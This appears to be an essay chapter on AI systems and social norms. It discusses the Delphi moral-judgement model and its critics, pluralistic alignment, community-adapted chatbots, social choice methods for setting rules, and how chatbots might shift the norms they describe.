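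In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi online and let anyone type in a situation. "Helping a friend" got the answer "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" got "it's bad". The demonstration drew more than four million queries, according to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched crowd workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on the same collection. Outside that collection, its answers could be very bad. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. It also judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" and only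 $15 billion "wasteful". Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

Delphi's ratings reflected some differences between cultures. It rated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also rated eating with the left hand in India as "normal", the mistake that the Sarah story in NormAd tests for.

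Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of the statements about rich or poor people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people rather than claims about how it should, but Delphi's output took the same form in both cases.

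This ambiguity is central to Talat, Blix and colleagues' critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). The first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, came out within weeks of Delphi's launch. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it modelled what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its developers intended.

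They also object to averaging moral judgements. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight comes close because the ox has a true weight, but they argue that morality has no such answer to converge on and that the average often just reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma. Societies have abandoned views like this by arguing about them, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. The crowd workers could have defended their judgements, but they had no control over how the model used them.

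I think Talat and colleagues are right about Delphi but claim too much about prediction. "Seventy per cent of Danes would find this rude" is a prediction and doesn't prescribe anything. Delphi could have avoided much of the objection by phrasing its answers that way and naming the American workers as its source. Social norms are also more like the ox than morality is, because on Bicchieri's account a norm consists of people's expectations. There is a fact about what a group expects, even when the expectation is unjust, so a survey can establish whether villagers disapprove of a marriage, though not whether they should.

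Changing the wording does not resolve the objection about responsibility. If a system misreports a community's norms to millions of people, that community needs someone to complain to.

Jiang and colleagues have since moved some way towards their critics' position. In their 2025 paper, they describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of American participants. They say that they don't necessarily endorse those judgements, and that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. They also tried to correct the crowd's prejudices with moral principles, following the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics must work from both people's judgements and principles. Adding ten moral rules from another philosopher, Bernard Gert, made a version of Delphi 3.7% more accurate on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain seems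 to justify the loss, but someone still had to choose which philosopher's rules to use.

### Several answers from one system

A single system can give more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could represent people who disagree.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
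- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

In the example of the 1,000 people, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain that most people accept the behaviour and some object. A steerable model would tell a member of either group what that group thinks. A distributionally pluralistic model would say "that's fine" in nine conversations out of ten and "don't do that" in the tenth, picked at random. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but it wouldn't help a guest who asks once before dinner. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness isn't always desirable, and ask which population a general chatbot should match.

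Overton pluralism seems the best fit for reporting norms, but it depends on who decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population agree, and they allow extra restrictions for safety. They suggest that developers could set a minimum level of support. A 5% minimum would include the view of the 100 objectors, but a 15% minimum would leave it out, and the user would never learn that they exist. If the minimum is very low, the model may present a fringe opinion as the equal of a common one. Stating how many people hold each view would help with both problems.

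Steerable pluralism fits the task of applying norms, but it carries the risk of stereotyping seen in the earlier tests. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of this risk, especially when a prompt describes people by a single broad attribute.

A model can describe every student's view of phone calls in the dining room, speak for each student in turn, or reproduce the whole distribution of views. None of these three approaches produces a common rule for the dining room.

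Later work has mostly made these ideas easier to build. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several community models and needed another model to summarize their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to set out several defensible perspectives by itself. This takes less computing, but it doesn't settle which perspectives an answer should include.

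Evaluation has moved more slowly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still uses the three definitions from 2024 and names two collections of survey questions as the widely used tests of distributional pluralism. Both are about opinions, so a model could pass them and still be poor at identifying what people expect of one another. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organizations' decisions and found that, in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's policy were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A model might likewise give a community's usual answer for reasons the community would reject, and then get an unusual case wrong.

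*LIVS* (2025) collected community members' preferences between images of public spaces, and about half of the comparisons were neutral. The paper attributes this to persistent tensions and concludes that no single fixed alignment can resolve every local conflict. The conclusion is plausible, but people may also have answered "neutral" because they liked both images equally.

### Many systems in place of one

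Leibo and colleagues doubt that developers should seek one well-balanced system. They define a norm by its enforcement, so a behaviour is normative if people in a large group conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. What is appropriate therefore varies with the community and the occasion. For example, swearing may be appropriate for an AI assistant helping a comedy writer but not for one helping a kindergarten teacher. They argue that a model designed to suit everyone ends up sounding like a corporate helpline and pleases nobody.

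In one proposal, a company provides a base model with basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers then adapt copies of it to their own norms, by writing rules into the prompt or training the model further. A religious forum and a secular one would end up with different chatbots built on the same base model. This avoids the cost of building a model from scratch and puts the people whose norms are at stake in charge of stating them.

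The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Leibo and colleagues draw mainly on theory and on the history of social media, where some users have left large networks for smaller ones whose rules they prefer. Models apply stated rules well, which supports the proposal, but nobody seems to have compared communities that maintain their own chatbots with similar communities that use a general one.

The authors acknowledge that an extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they see no simple rule for when the base company should step in. They also note that maintaining a community's chatbot takes work that benefits everyone, so members will be tempted to leave it to others. They hope that people will move to communities whose norms and workload suit them. That is realistic for a web forum but much less so for a teenager in a strict village, who may be the person who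 most needs a second opinion.

Adapting a chatbot to a community also does nothing for minorities inside it. If the 1,000 people above run their own chatbot by majority vote, the minority of 100 are no better off than under a global system, and perhaps worse off, because the majority now has a machine that repeats its view. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that communities have considered terrible things appropriate, such as slavery. The base model's safeguards are supposed to limit this, which means one system still states norms for everybody, though fewer of them.

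In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) identify what I take to be the central issue, which is whether people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough information and time to reason. Much thinking about AI assumes they would. If that is true, a single system could aim for the eventual agreement, but otherwise it would impose some people's values on the rest. Leibo and colleagues treat lasting disagreement as normal and ask how people can live together in spite of it, through courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. They say that whether views converge is a question for research. The GSEN's twenty-year comparison provides slight evidence against convergence, because the few norms that changed mostly moved in the same direction everywhere, and societies that move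 in parallel don't get closer together.

### Letting people choose the rule

Choosing a common rule requires a procedure as well as information. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should take that procedure from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Developers already combine preferences when they train a model on human ratings, but usually without deciding openly whom to ask or how to count the answers. Leibo and colleagues add that raters, like jurors, often apply instructions somebody else wrote instead of voting for their own preferences.

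Social choice theory clarifies the options, but choosing one still requires deciding how much a minority's objection should count. Suppose the possible rules run along a scale from strict to lenient, and everyone prefers rules closer to their own view. The median person's view then beats any other rule in a majority vote. For the 1,000 people, the median is +1.5, so voting produces the rule that ignores the minority. Minimizing the largest distance between the rule and anyone's view gives 0 instead, which leaves 900 people moderately unhappy to accommodate the other 100.

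Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system proposed a common rule. Participants in a small economic game voted on ways of redistributing money. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the votes, then had a learning system search for a policy that would win the most simulated votes. The policy it found won a majority among new participants. The result is encouraging, though the players were dividing money in a game and had no customs to defend.

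A good rule may be an option that isn't on the rating scale. Sydney Levine and three co-authors propose that moral rules are shortcuts to agreements that benefit everybody, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, one of the talks summarized in *I Know I Should* by Leibo, Levine and colleagues. The students, for example, might agree to take calls in the corridor. Averaging their ratings would never produce that rule, but it could suit both groups better than any compromise about calls at the table.

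People find such solutions by talking, and some researchers have used language models to help them. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, each member of a group privately writes an opinion. A model drafts statements that the group might accept, the members rank the drafts and criticize the top-ranked one, and the model revises it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the views within a group often moved closer together. The successful statements respected the majority's position but also included the dissenters' points.

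The procedure answers part of Talat and colleagues' critique, since participants can reject a statement that misrepresents them. Being able to reject statements might also protect people against a model that understates their differences. But a group can prefer a statement without having agreed to live under it as a rule.

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used public input to set a chatbot's rules. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting principles. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about equally capable.

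Both projects worked within one country, so neither shows what would happen if Nigerians, Danes and Koreans had to agree on a text. They have no common language, and the model may be much more accurate about some of them than others. Votes would also be hard to weight. India has more than 200 times as many people as Denmark, so Indians would far outvote Danes if every person had one vote, and a Dane would count for more than 200 Indians if every country did. Anyone running a global version would have to choose a weighting between these two and persuade people that it was fair.

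### Does stating a norm change it?

Norms depend on what people believe about each other. A chatbot that answers millions of questions could change those beliefs, which could in turn change the norms it describes.

The best-known evidence is about writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with or without a model's suggestions for how to continue. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. They also saved the Americans more time than the Indians. The study shows that a model's defaults can influence people who didn't ask for advice, but it doesn't show that anyone's norms changed. The experiment was short, and people who write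 about a festival in an American style may still celebrate it as they did before.

Leibo and colleagues give reasons to expect both more and less influence than this. Users and chatbots can reinforce each other's biases, and a chatbot that goes along with an offensive joke may teach the user that such jokes are acceptable. But a chatbot's answer carries less social information than a feed of friends' posts, and users may see it as the voice of a company and feel no pressure to conform. Johnson goes further and argues that models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values, so a test that reports a single verdict also affects what people take a model to be. She recommends reporting the full distribution of answers, which would at least show that the 100 objectors exist.

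Even a weak influence could matter if it always pushed in the same direction. Suppose two societies' ratings of a behaviour differ by one point, but a system describes them as only 0.13 apart, as GPT-5 would on average. If people's ratings moved 5% of the way towards the system's description every year, the real difference would shrink to about 0.65 in ten years. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be zero. But if developers kept retraining the system on the new ratings, and it kept understating the difference, the difference would eventually shrink to almost nothing. Researchers comparing the system with a new survey would then find that its errors had become smaller.

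An accurate system could also change norms. In the earlier example, if a chatbot correctly reported that most relatives found the family ceremony tiresome, the family might end the custom within a year and be relieved. If the report was wrong, the family could lose a ceremony that most members valued, and each would think the others had wanted to end it.
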